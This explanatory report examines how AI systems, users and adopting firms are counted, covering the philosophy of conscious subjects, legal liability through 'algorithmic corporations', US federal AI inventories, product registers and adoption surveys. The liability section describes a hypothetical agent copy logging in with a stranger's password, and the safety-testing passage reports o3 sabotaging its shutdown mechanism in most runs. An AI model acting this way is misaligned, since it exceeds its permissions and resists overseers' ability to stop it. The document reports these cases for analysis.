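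The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Nelson go further in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025). They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that belong together, such as one person's taste of tea and the memory it brings back at that moment. They choose this narrow definition because it makes their case harder to prove. Broader definitions, which include memory or personality, let subjects overlap more easily.

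Their argument starts with a system that isn't conscious, such as a very simple AI, and changes it in tiny steps until it is. Either consciousness appears suddenly at one step, or some steps fall between not conscious and conscious. A sudden jump would be surprising because the system changes only gradually. At the in-between steps, the number of conscious subjects might be a fraction, or there might be no fact about whether it is zero or one.

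The same reasoning applies to cases between one subject and several. According to one leading theory, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. An AI could broadcast some information to all its parts and some to only one half or the other. It would be hard to insist that such an AI contained exactly one subject or exactly two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge one exception, integrated information theory, which always yields a whole number of subjects. They regard that as a weakness, because tiny changes in structure can cause large jumps in the count.

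This argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't show that any current chatbot is a fraction of a subject. It also doesn't affect counts of servers or conversations. But it matters to anyone who plans to multiply the number of AI minds by some amount of welfare for each, because the number of minds may not exist in the form that calculation requires.

### Liability and the algorithmic corporation

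Courts can't wait for philosophers to agree on what counts as one AI system. Suppose Tom lets the chatbot book his holiday as well as plan it. The reasoning model starts four copies of itself to compare prices, and one of them gets a discount by logging in with a stranger's password. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need here. "Thin" identity connects the act to a responsible human, such as Tom or someone at the company. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent that did it, so that the law can penalise the agent itself.

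They argue that thin identity won't be enough. Tom didn't know about the password, and if he had to check every step, there would be little point in using an agent. The law handles a similar problem with human employees by holding the employee liable as well as, or instead of, the employer. They think penalties can work on AI agents if the agents pursue goals and adjust when an action is penalized. The agents don't need to be conscious or afraid of punishment.

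A penalty has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins called Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

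The resulting principle is to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. In Tom's booking, the original and its four copies count as one agent if they all only want the holiday booked, and as five if each wants to be the one that books it. The weights, instructions and visible behaviour could be the same in both cases. Since researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, a court would have trouble telling the cases apart. Copies with different instructions, or a group built on several companies' models, would make this even harder.

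The proposed remedy is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which identified humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Whichever AI manages it holds a secret digital key and can give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A bank or hotel checks the permission against a public register before dealing with the AI. Anything an AI does under a valid permission is legally the A-corp's act, and the chain of permissions leads back to the owners.

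That would provide thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the AI with the key has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that share it carelessly will waste their assets or lose them in lawsuits, and go out of business. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, whatever they contain.

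The remedy can trace responsibility without settling where one AI system ends and another begins. If Tom's A-corp authorised the booking, it is liable whether one agent or five were involved, and the stranger can sue it without knowing how many there were. Tom would normally risk only what he had put into the A-corp, though courts could hold him liable for more if he had left it without enough money or told it to break the rules.

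Deterrence is more doubtful because it depends on the AIs' goals. Suppose the copy that used the password cares only about finishing its own task and stops running a few minutes later. A fine next month can't influence it. The managing AI might still choose and supervise its copies more carefully, but only if its own goals last long enough for the A-corp's future money to matter to it. Arbel and colleagues concede that an instance may care about its own survival as well as the A-corp's. So their remedy replaces the question of which thing is the mind with the narrower, more testable question of which things have lasting goals, and how well it deters depends on the answer.

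They also accept that voluntary registration would miss many important cases, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle or an AI that lies about who it works for, and they want the law to require registration eventually. Even a mandatory register would be a poor count of AIs, because one A-corp could contain a single instance or thousands.

### Choosing a unit for the purpose

For liability, the useful unit is one that a victim can trace and that can pay damages. Today that is the person or company behind the system. If Maya and Tom each owned an A-corp, a regulator could record two A-corps and ignore the other counts in the table.

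The disagreement matters most for welfare, because the unit determines which acts could do harm. Deleting Maya's second conversation might end an individual if threads or virtual instances count as individuals, but it would leave the model-persona untouched. Withdrawing the fast model would end both of its personas, while Tom's thread could continue with the reasoning model. Since nobody can yet rule out the main candidates, it makes sense to report a range, from 2 to 5 in this example, or into the thousands if forward passes count. Forecasters need a more definite unit, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence.

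Someone measuring labour supply only needs to know how many instances are working at once, for how long, and how much they get done. Maya's two conversations supply no labour while she sleeps, however many minds they contain. Tom has four copies working, so they supply four streams of work even if they are legally and psychologically one agent.

Safety testers usually need to look at combinations of model and context. Tests of the fast model as a helpful assistant reveal little about what it does once it has drifted into another character, so it needs testing in both roles. The reasoning model needs testing when it takes over a conversation that another model began. The choice of unit also affects tests of whether models resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers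 added that this was the only copy and would never run again, models that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may only have been reacting to a more dramatic warning.

Whether an AI system is a set of weights or a single conversation affects how developers should respond when models resist shutdown. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. This could reassure an agent whose goals any copy of the weights could pursue, but it would give an agent that wants to finish its current conversation no reason to stop resisting.

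## Counting from government inventories and product registers

A government can count the AI systems in use by requiring people to declare them. The total depends on who has to report, what they must treat as AI, what counts as one entry, what they may leave out, and who merges the lists.

The US federal inventory began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress made it a legal requirement two years later, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the detailed rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies the five-part statutory definition of AI described earlier and makes the use case the unit of counting. A use case is one purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so a fraud filter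 and a chatbot at the same agency are two entries. Agencies must list planned uses as well as those in trial or full operation, and they should include a use when in doubt.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research, and they can withhold other entries from the public where the law allows. Each agency posts the rest on its own website. OMB then merges these public lists into one file on GitHub, according to its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

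### The 2025 total by stage

The merged file for 2025, which OMB completed in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 use cases.

The figure of 1,818 is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, gives totals for four stages of development. Subtracting those totals from the 3,611 entries leaves 338 with no stage.

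| Stage | Use cases | Share of 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment (in development or being bought) | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Agencies reported 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, for a total of 1,480. Adding all 338 entries with no stage gives 1,818, so whoever calculated that figure probably took the total number of entries and subtracted only the planned and retired uses. Some of the 338 may well be in use, but the file doesn't show how many.

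News reports blur these stages further. Government Executive called the 447 entries from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) "active", although 447 is the department's whole list. A year earlier, HHS had said that only 104 of its 271 entries were in operation and that 16 had been retired.

### Two totals for 2024

On 17 December 2024, a day after the deadline for submissions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, the updated edition (2025) listed 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies. Four agencies that reported late account for the entire increase of 376: the Justice Department with 240 entries, Transportation with 66, Education with 54, and the National Credit Union Administration with 16.

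The late entries also raised the number of uses that agencies labelled as affecting people's rights or safety from 227 to 351. All 124 additional uses came from Justice, so the December file left out over a third of the total.

The smaller total, 1,757, may have remained in use because officials publicised it first. The government's chief information officer, Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, announced "more than 1,700" uses at 37 agencies eight days before the date of the larger total, 2,133. Government Executive and Global Government Forum both measured growth from 1,757 and got 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) measured it from 2,133 and got about 69%. The 69% figure is fairer because the 105% figure compares a 2025 list that includes 314 entries from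 Justice with a 2024 list that has none.

### NASA's jump from 18 entries to 425

Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in one year, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its use had changed much. NASA had started listing research and development projects that it hadn't reported before, following changes in the requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. The administration was pressing agencies to use more AI, so NASA had little reason to play down any real expansion, and its jump is best read as new reporting.

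The 2024 figure was also an unusually low base. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell that year because new guidance clarified what counted as research and development. Energy's total then rose from 79 entries to 340 in 2025. The department had attributed an earlier rise, in 2023, to the same question of what counts as research, but FedScoop doesn't give its reason for the latest one.

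| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete 2024 file | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Updated 2024 file | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Updated file, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| Updated file, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The last row is also an imperfect measure of new use. It leaves out any real growth at Energy, and other agencies may have become more thorough in their reporting. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI remained in research or discovery, so its entries also add little to the number of systems in use.

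### Why reports give both 56 and 41 agencies

Government Executive attributes the 3,611 entries to 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings and AI Analytics give 41. For agencies that listed at least one use, 41 is the appropriate count.

The other 15 probably filed returns that added no entries to the main list. An agency that uses no AI must still notify OMB and post a notice on its website, and one that has only common office tools can report them on a separate form. This is an inference from the rules, but it fits both numbers.

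Mixing the two numbers shows growth that didn't happen. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, compares 56 agencies in 2025 with 41 in 2024, but the number with entries was 41 in both years. The agencies with entries did change, though. Brookings found that nine agencies listed uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine on the 2024 list must have had no entries in 2025.

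### What one entry can hide

Microsoft's Copilot assistant appears in 102 of the 3,611 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25, according to Government Executive. A count of distinct commercial products would therefore be much lower than a count of entries, while a count of users might be much higher because one entry can cover three analysts or an entire department.

Much of the everyday use of chatbots isn't counted in the 3,611. OMB names 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarising meetings, that agencies can report on a separate list, once each, however many offices have them. Any use that counts as high-impact still needs its own entry. According to FedScoop, OMB official Eric Ueland said that more than three-quarters of the main federal agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot with 10,000 users can therefore be one line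 on the separate list, while a small research team's experiment gets a full entry in the main inventory. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated licence counts for these common uses, which give a better idea of how many employees have access.

Agencies also divide their work into entries differently. According to Brookings, some listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it as high-impact. Many such duplicates would be easy to remove if every use had a permanent identifier, but several agencies, including HHS and the State Department, don't provide one.

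Retired projects also stay in the total, because OMB tells agencies to list a discontinued use once more in the following year's inventory, with its status changed, so that readers can see that it ended. The 314 retired entries are useful for tracking turnover, but any count of current systems has to exclude them. Adding several years' inventories together would be worse, because it would count a long-running system once for every year it appeared.

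Counts of risky uses are also hard to compare over time because the label's definition changed. In 2024 it covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes, such as decisions about people's rights. The 2025 label, "high-impact", requires the AI's output to be the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost the label and eight had gained it. The total number of labelled uses still rose from 351 to 445, but with the new definition, this rise doesn't directly measure growth in risk. AI Analytics also notes that 110 entries are labelled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", so a simple text search for "high-impact" returns 555 entries instead of 445.

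### What auditors found missing

The most detailed check on a single agency is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory had 126 active use cases. The agency had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, which left 61 for the public list. In December 2024, it had published 49 use cases when its internal inventory had 107.

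The audit shows that an agency can leave half of its AI off a public list without breaking any rule. This evidence doesn't justify doubling the whole federal total, because tax enforcement probably involves more secrecy than most civilian work.

GAO found errors in the internal list as well. It left out several AI tools that officials said the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. A system for spotting possible insider threats didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025, though work on it began in November 2022. The IRS had also deleted entries after discovering that they weren't AI. Some changes came from the reporting rules, which required agencies to list all regression models in 2023 but not in 2024.

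These delays distort growth. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022, so a total of 126 less than three years later looks like an increase of more than twelvefold. However, staff had started 43 other uses before that August which reached the inventory only in 2023 or later. Adding them gives a starting point of about 53:

apparent growth = 126 / 10 = 12.6 times

growth after adding the late entries = 126 / 53 ≈ 2.4 times

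The second figure is rough because some of the original ten may have been mislabelled or later split into several entries. It still suggests that over a third of the apparent increase (43 of 116 uses) came from the IRS listing AI it already had. Most of the increase was new AI, since the agency started 84 of its 126 active uses after June 2022.

Some agencies didn't report at all. A separate GAO audit in May 2026 found that the Small Business Administration had published its first inventory only that March, although it had used AI in a number of ways before 2025. Its AI therefore counted as zero in the government-wide total for 2024. Officials couldn't explain the gap, citing missing documents and staff turnover. An earlier GAO review of 23 civilian agencies also found gaps, and recommended that 15 of them add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with the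 guidance.

Brookings also noted that the inventories don't cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative launched in early 2025. This omission and the exemptions for defence and intelligence leave out some of the uses that people worried about government AI would most want to count. No one can estimate how many uses are missing from the 3,611 entries, because the exempt agencies may use AI at a very different rate from civilian ones.

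### Registers of products

Other registers record what companies put on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The list had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total and reports 1,451 for the previous year, so the list grew by about 11%.

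Each entry in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list represents a product authorised for marketing. That product might be software that reads scans in hundreds of hospitals, or a device that nobody has bought. FDA describes the list as a resource for identifying authorised AI-enabled devices, but it doesn't include all of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some health care AI as medical devices, so much of it falls outside the list. Hospital billing software, for example, might influence thousands of patients' costs without needing the agency's approval. The Medical Futurist found that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's total also excludes ChatGPT, which a patient might ask about a rash. The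 list is therefore a poor measure of how much AI doctors and patients use, though it is a good measure of how many AI products the FDA has authorised.

China's register of generative AI services uses a different filing criterion. Providers must file a service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Companies whose applications call a model that has already been filed register with local regulators instead. At the end of 2025 the register had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of February 2026 these totals had risen to 796 and 481. The regulator added another 72 services and 49 applications in March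 and April, Digital Policy Alert reported. That brings the totals to 868 and 530.

Keeping two lists partly solves the problem, raised in the first section, that one model can support thousands of products. A service with its own filed model and an application that borrows the model appear separately, so readers needn't mistake the 530 applications for new models. But the totals seem to be cumulative. The February figures exactly equal the December figures plus the new entries, so either no service closed or the published totals don't subtract closures. A company's private assistant, used only by its own staff, would normally have no reason to appear. The totals also don't show how many people use each service, so a chatbot with 100 million users and one with a few hundred could each add one to the count.

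The EU's database of high-risk AI systems can't yet provide a comparable total. The AI Act requires companies to register most systems in its listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, before putting them on the market, and public bodies must register their use of such systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for these systems, so a low count before December 2027 would be weak evidence of how many are in use. Even when the database is complete, public counts will omit systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which are registered in a section that the public can't see.

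## Counting users and adopting firms with surveys

Registers list products and declared uses, so they can't show how many people or firms use AI. Statistical offices survey people and firms to find out, and publish an adoption rate, the share who report using AI within a stated period. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys for late 2025. In one, 18% of firms reported using AI. In another, 41% of workers did, and in the third, 78% of workers reported that their employer did. These different measures explain some of the spread, but not all of it.

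### From answers to a rate

The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses each year. The sample covers most businesses with employees, but not farms, government bodies or religious organisations. The Bureau splits it into six groups of about 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each group is surveyed every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary, and Allen counted about 20,000 responses in each of the last four surveys of 2025, or roughly one for every ten businesses invited.

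Some kinds of firms answer more readily than others, so the Bureau weights the answers. Suppose it invites 900 small firms and 100 large ones. Ninety small firms answer, and 18 of them say they use AI. Twenty large firms answer, and 10 of them say they use it. Each small firm that answers represents ten firms (900 / 90), and each large one represents five (100 / 20).

unweighted rate = (18 + 10) / (90 + 20) = 25.5%

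weighted rate = (18 × 10 + 10 × 5) / (90 × 10 + 20 × 5) = 23%

The unweighted rate is too high because large firms use AI more and, in this example, were twice as likely to answer. The Bureau makes this kind of adjustment twice, once by state and size and once by industry and size. Neither adjustment helps if AI users are more willing to answer than other firms of the same size, state and industry. Nine in ten firms do not answer, so such a difference could matter, but nobody has measured it.

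The denominator includes people who answer "do not know", who made up 10 to 11% of respondents in late 2025. Leaving them out would raise the 18% to about 20%.

The reference period also affects the rate. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey that asks individuals whether they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) for their job. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they did, but only 35% had used it at work in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day that week. Allen also cites a survey in which 33% used it daily, but that is a share of workers who already use generative AI, rather than of all workers.

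None of these rates measures the number of AI systems. A bakery that writes one advertisement with ChatGPT counts as one adopting firm, and so does a bank that runs 300 systems of its own. The adoption rate stays the same if the bank adds another hundred systems, but rises if 10,000 bakeries start using ChatGPT, even though they all use the same product.

Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as AI. Until October 2026, the Census question listed machine learning as an example, so almost any firm with a spam filter could have said yes. No more than a quarter of firms said yes, so most respondents evidently take AI to mean something narrower, probably chatbots and similar tools.

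### The change of wording in November 2025

The Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when its survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes then, and that the rate had reached about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau deliberately worded the question narrowly to record significant uses of AI and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

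On 17 November 2025 it started asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. A furniture maker that used AI only for its advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

New use can explain very little of that rise. Some firms could have started using AI during the six weeks or so when a government shutdown interrupted the survey, but Allen found that the old rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, six weeks would add less than half a point (3.9 × 6 / 52 ≈ 0.45). The other six or seven points came from the change in wording.

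The size of the jump varied by industry. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, such as law and accounting. The larger proportional jump in manufacturing makes sense, because a factory can use AI in its offices without using it to make anything. An accountant who drafts a client's report with AI is using it to produce the service the client is buying.

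Joining the two series would show a surge that didn't happen. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on the old question, that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, reported AI use was about 12% in September 2025, about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. Most of the rise from 12% to 30% came from the new question. The wording stayed the same during the rise from 30% to 40.7%, so that rise is good evidence that more large firms were using AI.

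### The new series up to November 2026

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the rate of AI use in healthcare at 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

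The question changed again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence", and from 19 October the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Willison found that the examples had also changed, from mostly technical terms to business tasks such as marketing, pricing and customer service.

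These changes could push the rate in opposite directions. A small shop owner might not think of a chatbot as super intelligence, but might recognise one of the new examples. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

Consecutive surveys go to different businesses, so it is better to compare each group with its own answers twelve weeks earlier, when the question was still about AI. One group's rate rose from 21.8% to 24.2%, and the next group's from 22.4% to 25.0%. These rises of 2.4 and 2.6 points look normal, because in the four surveys just before the change, the rate was 2.1 to 3.2 points higher than twelve weeks earlier. Any effect of the new wording is probably small, unless the two changes are cancelling each other out.

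### The European comparison

European firms seemed to be ahead of American ones in adopting AI, even though American workers reported using it more. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes much of this discrepancy to the old American survey question and uses European data to estimate how many AI-using firms that question missed.

The main European survey, which the EU's statistical office Eurostat coordinates, gives firms a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. It also asks what they use them for. Of the EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, and only about 21% in production. If 21% of adopters use AI in production, the any-purpose rate must be nearly five times the production rate:

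any-purpose rate / production rate = 1 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8

In early 2025, about 7% of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. Based on the relationship economists found across European countries between this kind of use and use for any purpose, 34% of US firms would be using AI for some purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands. But when the Census Bureau asked later that year about use in any business function, 17% of firms said yes.

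The shortfall is larger than it looks because the two figures have different dates. The American production rate had reached 10% by October 2025, and the economists acknowledge in a note that their method then predicts 45.4%. Moving to the broader question should therefore have added about 35 points, but it added 7.

They consider two explanations for the gap. The first is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving those firms out of the American figures makes little difference. They put more weight on the second, which is that the European survey gives respondents a list of technologies. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember the software that transcribes the firm's meetings, but might say no to a general question about AI. Detailed supplements to the Census survey find higher rates, which supports this explanation. Allen adds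 that American respondents may still think the Bureau only wants to hear about substantial use, because the original question was meant to measure that.

The European ratio may also be the wrong one to apply. Many American firms sell services, and they may have read "producing goods or services" more loosely than European firms read a question about production processes. If a law firm already answered yes because its staff drafted contracts with AI, asking a broader question would not add it to the count. The smaller proportional jump in professional services is consistent with this explanation. If so, multiplying the American rate by five counts a lot of office use twice.

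The economists conclude that the gap between what firms and workers report was "mostly illusory". The change of wording supports only a weaker claim, that the old question understated firms' use by a factor of about 1.7. Even that claim undermines the early papers that took rates of 5 to 7% as evidence of slow adoption.

Eurostat's latest EU-wide figure for AI adoption by firms is 20.0% for 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives an EU figure of 13.5% for 2024, measured among enterprises with at least 10 employees. The 2025 figure is three points above America's 17%, but Eurostat's list of technologies could easily account for the difference.

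The EU rate has probably risen a good deal since then. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that AI use rose 17 points in a year, to 55% of enterprises in spring 2026. Finland was already well above the EU average, so its level is a poor guide to the rest of Europe, but a rise that large is unlikely to be confined to one country.

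A broader question gives a much higher rate for Europe too. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported a European Commission survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers set tasks and schedules, and some of those systems contain no AI. The 42% therefore doesn't show that adoption has doubled since Eurostat's 20.0%.

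### Weighting by employment

An ordinary adoption rate counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. Weighting firms by number of employees instead gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

Suppose a town has three firms: a hairdresser with 4 employees, a garage with 16 and an insurer with 180. Only the insurer has adopted AI, and 60 of its staff use it. One mechanic at the garage also uses a chatbot on his phone to write letters to customers, without telling his boss.

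- Share of firms that use AI: 1 / 3 = 33%
- Share weighted by employment: 180 / 200 = 90%
- Share of workers who use AI: 61 / 200 = 30.5%

The 90% figure accurately describes where people work, but it doesn't mean that nine in ten of them use AI. The insurer's other 120 employees count towards it even if they have never opened the software.

The Census Bureau's second AI supplement, a longer set of questions that it put to the full sample of 1.2 million businesses from November 2025, shows how much weighting matters in practice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports from it that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and 32% when weighted by employment. So the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of the workers, and the other 82% employed 68%. An average adopting firm was therefore about twice the size of an average non-adopting one:

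(32 / 18) / (68 / 82) ≈ 2.1

A firm that answers yes may use AI in only a few parts of its business. In the supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

### Why workers and executives report more

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between Allen's three surveys. The 78% is weighted by employment and comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is probably that the surveys sample firms of different sizes and count different units. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, so a rate that reflects them will be much higher.

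But the Census supplement, weighted the same way for about the same period, gives only 32%. Reweighting by size couldn't raise the Census rate to 78%, because even firms with at least 250 employees reported only 37% in spring 2026, so most of the difference must have another cause.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of AI. The Atlanta Fed gave executives seven categories, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. When Allen counts only firms that use large language models, the rate drops from 78% to 54%. Executives may also know about projects that the person filling in a Census form doesn't. Allen mentions, more cautiously, that they may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. The Atlanta Fed survey also had 1,032 responses, compared with about 20,000 for each Census survey.

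Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Adoption can therefore be high even when each person uses AI very little, so token volumes are a better guide to activity.

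The worker survey poses a different problem for the Census figures. According to the supplement, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, or 41% when weighted by employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. These two 41% figures shouldn't be equal. The weighted Census figure should be well above the share of workers who use AI themselves, because it includes everyone at a firm where anybody uses it, as with the insurer's 120 non-users.

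Some firms may not know that their staff use AI, or the worker survey may overstate use. The first is possible because the supplement found workers using AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it. The populations surveyed also differ somewhat. For example, the Census survey leaves out government employers. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

### Payment records and companies' user counts

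Payment records don't depend on what respondents know or remember. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, calculates the share of its business customers that pay for AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half did in September 2026. The post calls this more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. The Census rate for that month was about 24%. The Census rate is the better guide to American business as a whole, because firms that choose Ramp may well be quicker than most to buy other new software.

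Payment records also leave out employees who use free chatbots or AI features inside other software. This omission should lower Ramp's rate, so the fact that its rate is still higher strengthens the suspicion that its customers are unusual.

Adding up the customers of different AI companies counts many firms twice. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 40 pay OpenAI and 45 pay Anthropic, and 55 pay at least one of them. The two customer counts add up to 85, because 30 firms pay both:

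firms paying both = 40 + 45 − 55 = 30

Ramp can see which firms pay both OpenAI and Anthropic because it holds each firm's payments to the two companies. Nobody outside those companies can work out this overlap from the totals they announce.

The same problem affects products from one company, such as ChatGPT (over 1.2 billion weekly users) and the pair of ChatGPT Work and Codex (over 35 million). If everyone in the smaller group also uses ChatGPT, or the larger total already includes them, the combined total is about 1.2 billion. If none of them do, it is about 1.235 billion. The overlap hardly matters here because ChatGPT is so much bigger, but two chatbots with a billion users each could have anywhere from one to two billion users combined.

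These totals count accounts or browsers, and one person can use several. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1 billion people if each person had an average of 1.2 accounts or browsers, and 800 million if the average were 1.5. OpenAI hasn't published the average, so the claim that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week is plausible but doesn't follow from the count.

Weekly and monthly counts can also move differently when nobody joins or leaves. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, 40 of them every week and 60 once every four weeks, with those 60 spread evenly across the weeks. The weekly count is 55 (40 + 60 / 4) and the monthly count is 100. If 20 of the occasional users switch to using it every week, the weekly count rises 27% to 70 (60 + 40 / 4), while the monthly count stays at 100. A company that reports only the weekly count could accurately report rapid growth in weekly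 users even though nobody new had started using the chatbot.

Surveys of individuals avoid double-counting better than company records do, because someone with three accounts and two chatbots is still one respondent. Company records measure activity better, because people remember poorly how often they did something. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. The rates below are comparable only where the question, unit and weighting match.

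| Question | Unit | Weighting | Date | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | US firms | By firm | September 2023 | 3.7% | Tabarrok |
| AI in producing goods or services | US firms | By firm | Late 2025 | About 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| AI in any business function | US firms | By firm | Early November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| AI in any business function | US firms | By employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
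| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | US firms | By firm | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| Any of seven AI categories | US firms, answered by executives | By employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Generative AI for one's own job | US workers | By person | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Any of eight AI technologies | EU firms with at least 10 employees | By firm | 2025 | 20.0% | data.europa.eu |
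| Payment to an AI company | Ramp's US business customers | By firm | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |

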